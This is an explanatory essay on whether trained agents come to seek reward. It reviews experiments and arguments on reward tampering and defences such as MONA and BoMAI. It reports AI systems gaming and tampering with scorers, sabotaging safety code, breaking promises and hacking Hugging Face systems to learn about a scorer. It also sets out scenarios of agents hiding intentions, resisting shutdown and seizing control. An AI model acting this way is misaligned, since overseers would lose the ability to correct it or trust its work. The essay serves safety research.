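*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which agents can interfere with their feedback. The agent collects apples, and pairs of blocks replace the usual reward channel. The distance between the two blocks in a pair, measured along one axis, encodes the reward, so an agent that pushes or carries a block changes the number it receives. Moving the base block falsifies the reading permanently, while moving the other block falsifies it only temporarily.

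In one task, small apples are worth 1. A large apple is worth 10 and ends the episode, but it lies behind a door that unlocks only when the agent stands on a sensor. Three agents behaved very differently:

- An agent that learned from the reward reading went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. Moving a block changed the reading far more than an apple did.
- An agent that learned to imitate demonstrated actions, which also reached it through blocks, collected apples and left the blocks alone. It did somewhat worse than the demonstrator.
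- An agent that received a rating for each action, and tried to maximise the rating at each step separately, mostly collected apples. When an apple brought it next to a block, it picked up the block and carried it.

The reward-trained agent chose to get reward without doing the task rather than do the task, as Turner's test requires, but only in a single environment where tampering was easy to discover. We can't tell from its behaviour whether it predicted the reward or had just learned a habit of carrying blocks.

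Kumar and colleagues expect accidental tampering to be harder to avoid when the task brings an agent into contact with its feedback. For example, a robot that has to talk to its supervisor has more opportunities to influence the supervisor than one that only moves objects. They summarise the agents' behaviour without detailed measurements and leave anti-tampering designs for future work. They find that the type of feedback matters, but they don't test current-reward-function optimisation.

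### When the planner's reward function is wrong

A planner with a fixed reward function has no reason to seize its reward button, but it pursues whatever the function rewards, including outcomes that the designers rewarded by mistake. This is a particular problem if the function is a learned model, because the planner looks for the plans that the model scores highest, and some of those scores are too high.

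Suppose a learned reward function greatly overrates one plan in 10,000. A planner that examines 100 plans has about a 1% chance of finding one. The chance rises to 63% if it examines 10,000 plans, and to nearly 100% if it examines 100,000. Better search can therefore make the agent behave worse unless the reward function improves too. Errors in MuZero's learned values probably caused a similar failure in Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search.

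A fairly small error can be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies reward functions that reward a useful step as if it were the goal. Its three-state example can describe the rubbish robot. Suppose the robot waits an average of 100 steps for a can to appear, then holds the can for one step and drops it in the bin on the next. The person's true reward is 0 for waiting, −1 for holding a can and 20 for dropping it in the bin. Binning every can earns 19 per 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

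Now suppose the learned function gives 1 for each step the robot holds a can, because people like to see it about to bin one. Binning every can scores 21 per 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, but holding the same can forever scores 1 per step. The planner therefore never lets go of the can, and the true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. With these numbers, any value above about 0.2 for holding a can has the same result.

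Marklund and colleagues also explain how a function could acquire this error. A common method learns rewards from people's choices between short clips of behaviour and assumes that people judge only what happens in each clip. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, the method can learn a state's value instead of its reward. With unlimited data on suitable one-step clips, it learns the value exactly, apart from a constant.

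Their theorem about slight errors applies only to the three-state example. They expect, but have not proved, that similar failures occur wherever high rewards are rare and a useful but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. The failure doesn't depend on search, since any agent that maximised the mistaken function well enough would keep holding the can.

The person could correct the robot by updating its reward function but, as before, a TI-aware robot that scores 1 per step for holding a can would expect to lose by the update and would have a reason to prevent it. A TI-unaware robot would accept the update unless it had already done something that locked the person out of the room.

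## Whether training without built-in planning can produce reward-seeking agents

The planners described so far compare future rewards because their designers built the comparison in. REINFORCE and other model-free methods have no built-in comparison, and Turner argued in 2022 that under these methods reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal. Gwern objects that a model-free method can train a network that learns to compare future rewards itself. Small experiments support this objection. The evidence from language models is newer and harder to interpret, partly because these models are trained on text about graders and rewards before they receive any reward.

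### Gwern's two-armed bandit

Gwern imagines using REINFORCE to train two networks on a two-armed bandit, a machine with two levers, or arms, that pay out at different rates. One network takes no input and only outputs the probability of pulling each arm. The other is a recurrent network, which carries information from one pull to the next and receives its past rewards as input.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the better arm gives a reward of 1 on 75% of pulls and the worse arm on 25%. The left arm is better at first, and the simple network learns to pull it 99% of the time. If someone then stops the training and swaps the arms, the network keeps pulling left 99% of the time, because reward is not one of its inputs. If training resumes with a step size of 0.5, the network needs about 430 pulls to get back to an even split, ignoring chance variation, and it has to relearn again after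 the next swap.

The recurrent network trains on many sessions in which the arms occasionally swap, and the designers then freeze its weights. When the left arm stops paying, the network gets a few 0s and moves to the right arm, although its weights have not changed. In Gwern's example this takes about five pulls. Suppose a statistician knew the payout rates and also knew that the arms have a 1% chance of swapping before each pull. After a long run of rewards from the left arm, the statistician would reason like this:

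| 0s in a row from the left arm | Probability that the right arm is now better |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 4 | 61% |

Each 0 triples the odds that the arms have swapped, because the worse arm fails three times as often. The statistician would therefore change arms after the fourth 0. Training favours a recurrent network that does roughly the same, because it earns the most reward.

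REINFORCE has no model of the arms, yet it can produce a network that acts as if it had one. Gwern concludes that even if a learning rule doesn't pursue reward, the networks it trains might. Gwern compares this to evolution, which can't plan but produced people who plan and want to win at Go.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues had demonstrated the effect years earlier in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). They used a model-free method to train recurrent networks on families of related tasks, including bandits. The networks still learned within each new task after their weights were frozen. On one task, which psychologists use to distinguish planning from habit, the network behaved like a planner. This kind of training is now called meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-learning for short.

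*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik et al., 2020) examined meta-trained networks on simple prediction and bandit tasks. The networks' behaviour and internal states closely matched those of an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly and acts on them to get the most reward. AIXI is the same type of agent, but it considers every computable environment rather than just a few kinds of bandit. Ordinary training could therefore approach AIXI's behaviour through meta-learning, within the range of tasks that the training covers.

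### Whether tracking reward means wanting it

Turner's test requires a choice between reward and the task, so it doesn't apply to the bandit, where getting reward is the whole task. The frozen recurrent network would face that choice if it had a third option, a switch that writes a 1 into its reward input while the machine pays nothing. If the network ever flipped the switch, the 1s would look like payouts from an excellent new arm, and it would probably keep flipping. It would then be acting like Cohen's agent, which learns to treat whatever number the camera records as its reward.

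The same kind of training can produce a network that ignores the number. Gwern mentions adding an input that indicates which arm is paying. A network with this input could change arms without first making a failed pull, and would gain little from its record of past rewards. If someone later made the indicator point to the worse arm, the network would presumably follow it and lose reward. Which input a network learns to follow depends on which one best predicted payouts in training.

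Even a network that follows its rewards does not have to predict them. Gwern points out that once training has found the solution, the recurrent network could be replaced by a rule that needs much less computation. The rule would repeat the last action if recent rewards add up to more than five, and otherwise change arms. It makes no predictions, so it could never infer that an untried button would give a reward.

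Gwern's example also relies on conditions that the rubbish robot doesn't meet. The recurrent network receives its rewards as input, and what earns them changes with each swap. If putting cans in the bin always earns the reward, a robot gains nothing by keeping track of the reward. (Gwern thinks a large network without memory might still learn to switch quickly if training never stopped, by using the changes to its weights as a memory.) A general-purpose assistant is closer to the bandit case, since every user brings a new task and the assistant has to work out what counts as success. Cohen starts from the same observation in arguing that general agents will form hypotheses about reward.

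### Planning that training produced by itself

In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a recurrent network that had learned the game by model-free training. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's internal activity, and found that this activity represented where the agent would go and which way it would push the boxes. These plans improved when the network had extra computing steps before it moved. When the researchers wrote a different plan into the network's activity, the agent tended to follow it.

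This is good evidence for Gwern's claim that model-free training can produce a planner, but it doesn't show what the planner is trying to achieve. The plans that Bush and colleagues found consist of movements and pushes. A network would need these plans whether its goal was to get boxes onto the marked squares or to get the reward for putting them there.

The network could be planning like either the function planner or the signal planner from the previous section, and the two would make identical moves in ordinary Sokoban levels.

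### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that an agent can learn to pursue something that merely accompanied its reward. Their agent played CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully.

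This agent pursued neither the reward nor the task its designers had in mind. The result supports Turner's point that selecting for reward also selects for anything that always comes with it. But it is a weak test of whether an agent could learn to pursue reward, because the agent saw only images of the game and had no reward input.

The usual remedy is to train on more varied levels, including some where the coin is not at the end. An agent that runs to the right would then lose reward, and training would correct it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this remedy may fail for an agent that pursues reward itself. Such an agent goes where it expects the reward to be, wherever the designers put the coin. As long as it predicts correctly, it scores as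 well as an agent with the intended goal, so training has no mistake to correct.

### Language models that set their own reward

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) reports the most literal experiment on wireheading in language models, in which a model chose its own reward. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE to train two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds per run. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence.

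There were three versions of the training:

- In the control version, the reward was the true score for the answer.
- In the "honest" version, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the true score.
- In the "selfgrade" version, the model's own grade was the reward.

Africa and Ting first prove a simple result about the selfgrade version. Suppose the model can always give itself a reward of 1, while honest grading earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1. The best policy is then to give itself a 1 every time, because this gains at least 1 − r at the current step and loses nothing later. Like the results about AIXI, the proof describes the policy that earns the most reward, but it doesn't show that training will find that policy.

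In the experiment, training did get close. On summaries in the selfgrade version, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the true score was about 0.05. In the control version, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure inflation as the average grade minus the average true score. Inflation reached about 0.92 for summaries but about 0.20 for film reviews.

Only part of this inflation came from control over the reward. In the honest version, where high grades earned nothing, inflation on summaries was still about 0.55. The difference between the two versions, about 0.37, is a better estimate of the effect of letting the grade set the reward. Some of the 0.55 may come from how the true score is measured. It counts word overlap with a reference summary, so even a decent summary can score low.

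The selfgrade models need not have wanted reward or known that their grades determined it. Suppose a model gives grades of 0.5 and 1 equally often, and the baseline is their average, 0.75. REINFORCE then makes grades of 1 more likely, because they are 0.25 above the baseline, and grades of 0.5 less likely, because they are 0.25 below it. The model comes to give 1s more often without needing to know that they bring more reward, much as the robot that bumps into its button can acquire a habit of pressing it.

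The models also never had to choose between reward and the task, because a model could write an excellent summary and also give it a grade of 1. Mistral did something like this in arithmetic, inflating its grades while keeping an accuracy of 0.75. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and high grades as additive sources of reward. A simpler explanation is that the reward no longer depended on the answers, so training didn't particularly favor changing what Mistral already knew. The experiment shows that training readily reinforces control over a reward channel, but it doesn't meet Turner's test.

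### Reward hacking in Anthropic's production training

Anthropic used a more realistic setting in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. For example, when the researchers asked it to work on code for AI-safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of cases.

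Training directly reinforced the cheating, so the cheating alone doesn't show that the model wanted reward. The sabotage is hard to explain as reward-seeking because it earned the model no reward. It seems more likely that training made the model into the kind of agent that cheats and acts against its developers.

In further support of this interpretation, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the other misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. Models that exploit a scorer can therefore have quite different dispositions, depending on how they understand what they are doing. Højmark and colleagues call such instructions only a partial remedy, because later work found that they can still lead to undesirable behaviour.

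### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues call the process that scores a model's output its grader, and they tried to separate what the grader rewards from what everyone else wants. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This definition is narrower than Turner's because it excludes a mere habit that happens to earn reward, but also broader because it doesn't require the model to prefer reward without the task.

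Simply telling a model what its grader likes doesn't work well, because the model may not believe the claim or may suspect a test. When the researchers told GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, that the grader and the user wanted different things, it treated the contrast as a test and submitted the code the user preferred.

They therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. An AI model wrote thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that treated an invented fact as true. One set, for example, described a grader that gave higher scores to Python code with double quotation marks. The documents never showed an AI acting on the fact, so that the trained model could not simply copy the behaviour.

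A model that learns that graders like double quotes and starts using them may still have concluded that users like them too. To rule this out, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader preferred double quotes and users preferred single ones, and the other learned the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, the model puts the grader's preference above the user's.

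They used three harmless choices of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European law as a control. To check the method, they trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please one authority, and the measurement usually identified the right one. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the original model's leaning towards the grader and to weak training.

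They then applied the method to four snapshots from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, a run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each snapshot and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later snapshots favored the grader more strongly, whichever authority it was compared with. Preferences between the other authorities changed little. The rise was not clear in every set of tasks, and the result comes from a single training run.

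#### Breaking a promise

In another experiment, the choice was no longer harmless. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The models broke the promise at these rates:

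| Snapshot of o3's training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

The late snapshot already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. After it learned that the grader valued honesty, the rate fell to 9%, even though the same documents claimed that the company's leaders wanted the task finished. In a second scenario, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, the late snapshot was again much more sensitive to the grader than the early one.

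The 9% result comes closest to Turner's test. In the other 91% of cases, the late snapshot kept its promise instead of finishing the task, apparently because it believed the grader would reward this. That is above the 70% in Turner's prediction, but the prediction also requires diverse tasks and attempts to influence the reward signal itself. Reward-seeking also doesn't account for all of the 91%, since the early snapshot kept its promise in 76% of the same cases. The researchers suspect that documents with a lot of discussion of honesty made both snapshots more honest.

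Another of their tests presents Turner's choice more directly. A user asks for an odd number, but information attached to the request shows that a grader rewards even ones. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, a late snapshot decided to ignore the user and satisfy the grader. Across their tests for reward-seeking, the two o3 snapshots took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts. This is far too often to dismiss, but it is not the reliable preference that Turner's definition requires.

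#### A grader's rule and a reward signal

Even a model that always sided with its grader might not care about the reward signal. If it writes single quotes because the grader scores them higher, it may want the number the grader sends, as a signal planner would, or it may have adopted the grader's rule as its own standard, as a function planner would. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to let the model change its recorded score without satisfying the grader's rule.

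Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that pursues approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both would follow the grader's preferences while being graded.

They did find a link between cheating and sensitivity to the grader. Redwood Research gave them two models that had learned through reinforcement learning on coding tasks to alter the tests that checked their work. On short Python tasks, the researchers measured how far each model shifted towards whichever of two ways of building a list the grader preferred. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, another openly available model, it rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how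 to alter them.

A model can learn a fact from the documents but fail to recall it during a task, so a small shift doesn't prove that the model is indifferent to its grader. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. The comparison between snapshots is more trustworthy than any single percentage, because an imbalance in the documents would affect early and late snapshots alike.

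Other companies' models show some of the same signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never brought it up. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model earned less reward in training. This suggests that the model was using that representation to earn reward, but it doesn't show that the model would give up the task for reward.

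### The agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills and were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how they found a way to communicate. METR's investigators and a researcher from Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, of which about 700 joined the attack.

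To find out why, the investigators had AI systems analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
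| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60 of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and around 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records. METR warns that these categories were often hard to tell apart and that nobody had time to check the classifications in detail. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, also ranks learning how the scorer worked as the most common reason, and says that agents wanted to know this so they could trick the scorer or tamper with it.

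Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce answers that the scorer would have accepted. But they wrongly believed that it would also read the record of their work and fail them for getting the answers improperly. They then spent much of their effort trying to satisfy or deceive this imagined check. As in Højmark and colleagues' experiments, the agents' beliefs about the scorer drove their behavior.

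This is evidence that the agents wanted a passing score even when they hadn't done the task as intended, but it doesn't meet Turner's test. When agents started looking for ways to cheat, a mistake in the test had usually made their task impossible. They could either try to pass without doing the task or get nothing. They couldn't choose to do the task and go without the score, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they would have preferred the task or the score.

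A desire for a high personal score can't explain all of the agents' behavior. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would give the group information but were almost certain to make them fail. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this if it had anything to lose. However, several of these agents believed the scorer would fail them anyway, and one reasoned that its utility might already be near zero. Another agent prepared an experiment for the group but cancelled it because the risk to its own task seemed too high for the likely benefit. METR also found many agents sharing discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and saw no sign that agents tried to benefit from others' work without contributing.

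OpenAI's report offers a different explanation. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), OpenAI writes that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they put more effort into reasoning. Reece adds that the agents seemed to influence one another. Reinforcement learning could produce such persistence without making reward the goal. If training rewards only finished tasks, an agent that is stuck can earn reward only by trying again.

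METR (2026) had reported similar behaviour in June. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that wants to finish its task has no reason to fake completion unless it also cares how the result will look to someone, so the faking is more consistent with reward-seeking than with simple persistence. But training can also reinforce faking directly whenever a scorer fails to notice it.

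Persistence and reward-seeking predict different behaviour on tasks that an agent can solve. A merely persistent agent would do the work and look for a way round it only when stuck, whereas a reward-seeking agent would cheat whenever that seemed the surer way to a high score. The search for cheats usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible. This favours persistence, but only slightly, because an impossible task also gives a reward-seeking agent its strongest reason to cheat.

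## What reward pursuit would mean for safety

Cohen and Bengio argue that an agent that only wants reward would be dangerous even after it gained control of its reward signal, because it would try to protect its future reward from anyone who might take it away. If Turner is right, most trained agents won't pursue reward, but they could still be dangerous because nobody chose their goals.

### Whether a wireheading agent would sit idle

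Suppose the rubbish robot has jammed its button down and receives the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It can't get more reward by clearing rubbish, so it has no reason to do so. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that once an agent has found an easy way to get high reward, it won't be inclined to stop. The reassuring view is that such an agent is useless but harmless, and that people can switch it off and try another design.

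But if people switch it off, the robot loses all its future reward, so it gains from anything that makes an interruption less likely. With the button jammed, precautions may not reduce its reward. If locking the door lowers the risk even slightly, the robot does better by locking it. It might sit idle only if none of its actions could affect its future reward. That was true of Aslanides's wireheading agent, because nobody in its maze could switch it off.

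The robot can also use resources to protect itself, such as a spare battery against power cuts or a wall against people. Some risk always remains, so it always has a use for more resources. Cohen therefore expects an advanced agent that meets his assumptions to compete with people for energy. People who give out the reward themselves are especially at risk. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter pointed out in 2005 that AIXI might manipulate or threaten them to increase its rewards.

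How much the robot would sacrifice for protection depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance at each step that someone disconnects the button for good. The robot could remove this risk by building a barricade, but it would get no reward while it was building. Without discounting, the risk costs it the following:

| Steps the robot looks ahead | Expected reward if it sits idle | Expected reward lost to the risk |
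|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.96 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

A robot that looks 10 steps ahead won't give up even one step of reward for the barricade, whereas one that looks 10,000 steps ahead would spend thousands of steps on it. The argument that a robot would seek resources on a large scale therefore requires a long horizon. A robot with a short horizon can still be dangerous, because it has a reason to stop someone who is already walking towards the plug.

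### Why a reward-seeking agent might behave well at first

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues compare an AI to a bear cub that learns to do tricks for fish. Once the bear is grown and realises it can take the fish from the trainer's hands, it no longer needs to do the tricks. They argue that an AI could likewise notice that each past success ended with a high number in some memory location, and infer that writing to that location should earn reward in every future task.

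An AI that openly tampered with its reward would risk being shut down. It would also need electricity and replacement parts for as long as it wanted reward, so Bengio and colleagues think its plans could extend to much of the economy. Until it had a workable plan for taking over, it would do better to hide its intentions. It might even do its ordinary work only to avoid suspicion, because the reward for that work would be tiny compared with the reward from tampering. Bengio and colleagues describe this scenario as speculative.

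The incentive to wait also depends on the horizon. As before, suppose that honest work brings the robot 0.5 per step, control of the button brings 1, and a failed attempt means permanent shutdown. An attempt now has a 60% chance of success, but an attempt 50 steps from now would have a 95% chance.

| Discount factor | Honest work for ever | Try now | Work for 50 steps, then try |
|---|---|---|---|
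| 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 59 | 77 |

The patient robot works normally for 50 steps, then tries to tamper and almost always succeeds. The impatient one tries at once and fails four times in ten, and those failures reveal its goal to people. A shorter horizon can therefore make a reward-seeking agent easier to catch, even if it doesn't stop the agent from tampering.

### The dangers if Turner is right

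If training gives the robot a goal of clean floors, the robot may leave its button alone for the reasons Turner gives. But people make floors dirty, so a capable robot could have reason to lock everyone out of the building. It could also have reason to stop anyone from reprogramming it, just as the agent in Turner's blueberry example avoids an experience that would change its goal. Protecting a goal this way is reassuring if the goal is good, but it also means that an agent with a bad goal will resist correction.

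Turner had studied how widespread such incentives are in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He found that agents that optimise their average reward over an unlimited future would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. This is roughly because a deactivated agent has only one possible future, while an active one can choose among many. Suppose a robot could end up in any of 100 final situations, only one of which has its power off. If its goal ranked them at random, its top choice would have the power on in 99% of cases.

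The thesis also speculates that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to seek nearly all available resources, but acknowledges that researchers don't yet formally understand whether, when or why power-seeking agents would disempower others.

These results are about agents that choose optimally for some objective. If Turner is right about reward, they apply to a trained network only when it has acquired some other long-term goal. The robot with four reflexes has no such goal, so it wouldn't defend its power switch. The danger would then depend on which goals training produces and how far ahead the agent plans.

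### What each view tells designers to do

If capable agents will pursue reward, designers need to secure the reward channel and limit the planner. In *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes considers how far security alone could go. He imagines an AI that wants its owner to press a button. The owner gives it $100,000 and promises to press the button if the AI turns this into $1 billion and a year of checks finds no illegal or underhand behaviour. Honest work is then the AI's best way to get the button pressed, even if it doesn't care about the owner.

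This lasts until the AI can manipulate the owner or take the button. Byrnes thinks it might then force people to press the button, drug them so that they want to, or build a robot to do it. It would probably also want to eliminate most or all humans so that nobody could interfere. He calls the approach a terrible plan, but he expects people to try it. They might ask the AI for a better plan while they still control the button, though Byrnes thinks escaping their control would be easier for the AI than solving the problem.

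Nick Bostrom suggested replacing the button with a stream of secret codes that people could quickly destroy. The AI would get 99% of its maximum utility from the first code, 99% of the remainder from the second, and so on. Suppose that losing a code ends the stream, and that the AI has less than a 1% risk of losing the next code if it cooperates and at least a 2% risk if it rebels. Cooperation is then worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, while rebellion is worth at most 0.98, even if it secures every later code. The AI therefore cooperates, but the margin may be very small. If it thinks there is a 2% chance that people will break their promise, it no longer has this incentive to cooperate.

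*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* makes two other suggestions. The reward function could be an agent that looks for situations the AI scores highly but people don't. Or designers could give reward for anticipated future states, so that the AI is penalised for planning to overwrite the reward function before it does so. The second suggestion resembles planning with the current reward function, and it needs a reward function that can detect tampering in a predicted future.

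If Turner is right, a secure button does little to prevent the robot from locking people out of the building. Designers would instead have to study which goals training produces, for example by varying what accompanies reward and by testing the agent in situations where different possible goals would lead to different actions. This approach could fail if Cohen is right, because varied training may not correct an agent whose goal is reward itself.

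Some precautions make sense on both views. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving an AI narrower knowledge, fewer possible actions or a shorter planning horizon. They also propose "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate the probability of harm from another AI's proposed action without pursuing goals of its own. People could then block an action that looked too risky, whether the agent had chosen it to get reward or for some other goal. The protection would depend on how accurate the estimates were, and Scientist AI is still a research proposal.

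### Byrnes's argument about agents that learn from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predicted in 2025 that a new generation of agents would gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience. They also suggested a way to make such agents follow users' wishes. If a user asked for help getting fitter, for example, a neural network would turn measurements such as heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward, and the user's feedback would adjust the network over time.

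Byrnes agrees that such agents are coming but argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the plan would fail. The agent could get more reward by threatening to kill the user unless they exercise, or by taking the user's step counter and attaching it to a paint shaker. It could also stop the user from switching it off or changing its goals, so later feedback might come too late to help.

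A better reward function would not be enough either, because the agents Byrnes has in mind plan with learned values. If a mistaken value leads an agent to copy itself elsewhere or edit its reward function, further training comes too late to correct that value. Byrnes's argument therefore doesn't require the agent to want the reward signal. Like Turner, he accepts that an agent may avoid a reward that would change what it wants.

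Today, developers fix bad behaviour by switching the agent off, changing the reward function or the training environment, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work, and to produce impressive and profitable systems, until an agent can plan for the possibility of a shutdown. He compares such planning to packing lunch in case the cafeteria is closed. A developer who had fixed every earlier problem could then have no way of telling that an agent's good behaviour was only a pretence.

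Byrnes applies this to planners in the style of MuZero. He thinks that language models get their apparent kindness largely from imitating human text, and that reinforcement learning has begun to erode it. He thinks a solution probably exists but says nobody has a good plan yet. His essay gives strong reasons to reject Silver and Sutton's sketch, but weaker support for his claim that callousness is the default for such agents, because nobody has built one with the abilities he describes.

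### Myopia and MONA

Cohen and colleagues consider several ways of avoiding their conclusion, including myopia, imitation, quantilisation and risk aversion, and have concerns about all of them. A myopic agent has a short horizon and, in the extreme case, maximises only its next reward. Cohen said on Hear This Idea that you could probably train a myopic dog to do tricks, but an ordinary dog also knows to come into the room where the treats are, which takes planning.

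Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to keep the benefits of planning by letting the overseer do it. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of the full return, MONA trains each action on

immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. For the rubbish robot, driving to the desk was worth 9 because of the button presses that would follow. Under MONA, the drive earns only the person's approval, and the person sees no point in it. Driving towards a can earns more, so training favours that.

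Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control the immediate reward and the approval for that action, but not any later state or reward. It may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about that action.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, which bad code could pass. With MONA, it got less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests.
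- A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The right answer matched nationality every time and the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor didn't catch this. With MONA, changing the stated nationality had no effect on the decisions.
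- A simulated agent had to push one block into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. A planner with a long horizon blocked the camera with one block and got paid for pushing in both. The MONA agent pushed in one block.

In the third setting, Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon and the accuracy of the approval. The agent became more likely to block the camera as the horizon grew. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with very noisy approval, the researchers found a horizon at which it did the task without cheating.

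The MONA experiments used three settings, all designed so that cheating took several steps. In the programming setting, the model also started with an instruction to be a bad programmer, so that it had room to improve. The experiments show that MONA can remove an incentive to cheat when designers know where it is, but they provide less evidence about more complicated tasks.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. If a can lay beside the button, the robot could press the button for an immediate reward. MONA also requires that the approval not depend on what actually happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the loan model make the decision, the trained model learned to signal nationality to the copy.

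The main drawback is that MONA agents won't learn good plans that people don't understand. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol at first looked like a mistake to top players, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring for those. Byrnes considers MONA too limiting because he thinks a truly general AI will probably need long-term goals.

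A short training horizon also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that deception can trade reward now for reward later, which a myopic agent shouldn't do, but it still raises the concern that training might produce a deceptive agent. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning provides. A language model could have acquired long-term aims from its earlier training.

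### BoMAI

Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter proposed a boxed version of myopia in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). Their agent, BoMAI, sits in a sealed room with a human operator who gives it tasks and rewards. It tries to maximise reward only within the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode. BoMAI can still influence the outside world by persuading the operator to do something after leaving, but it earns no reward from this because the episode is already over.

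This works only if BoMAI models its situation correctly. Its model might instead treat the reward as the number the computer's memory will contain next week, after people outside have had a chance to change it. As with Cohen's camera, past rewards may fit both models equally well. BoMAI therefore gives less weight to models that need more memory, and a model that includes the outside world should need more than a model of the room alone.

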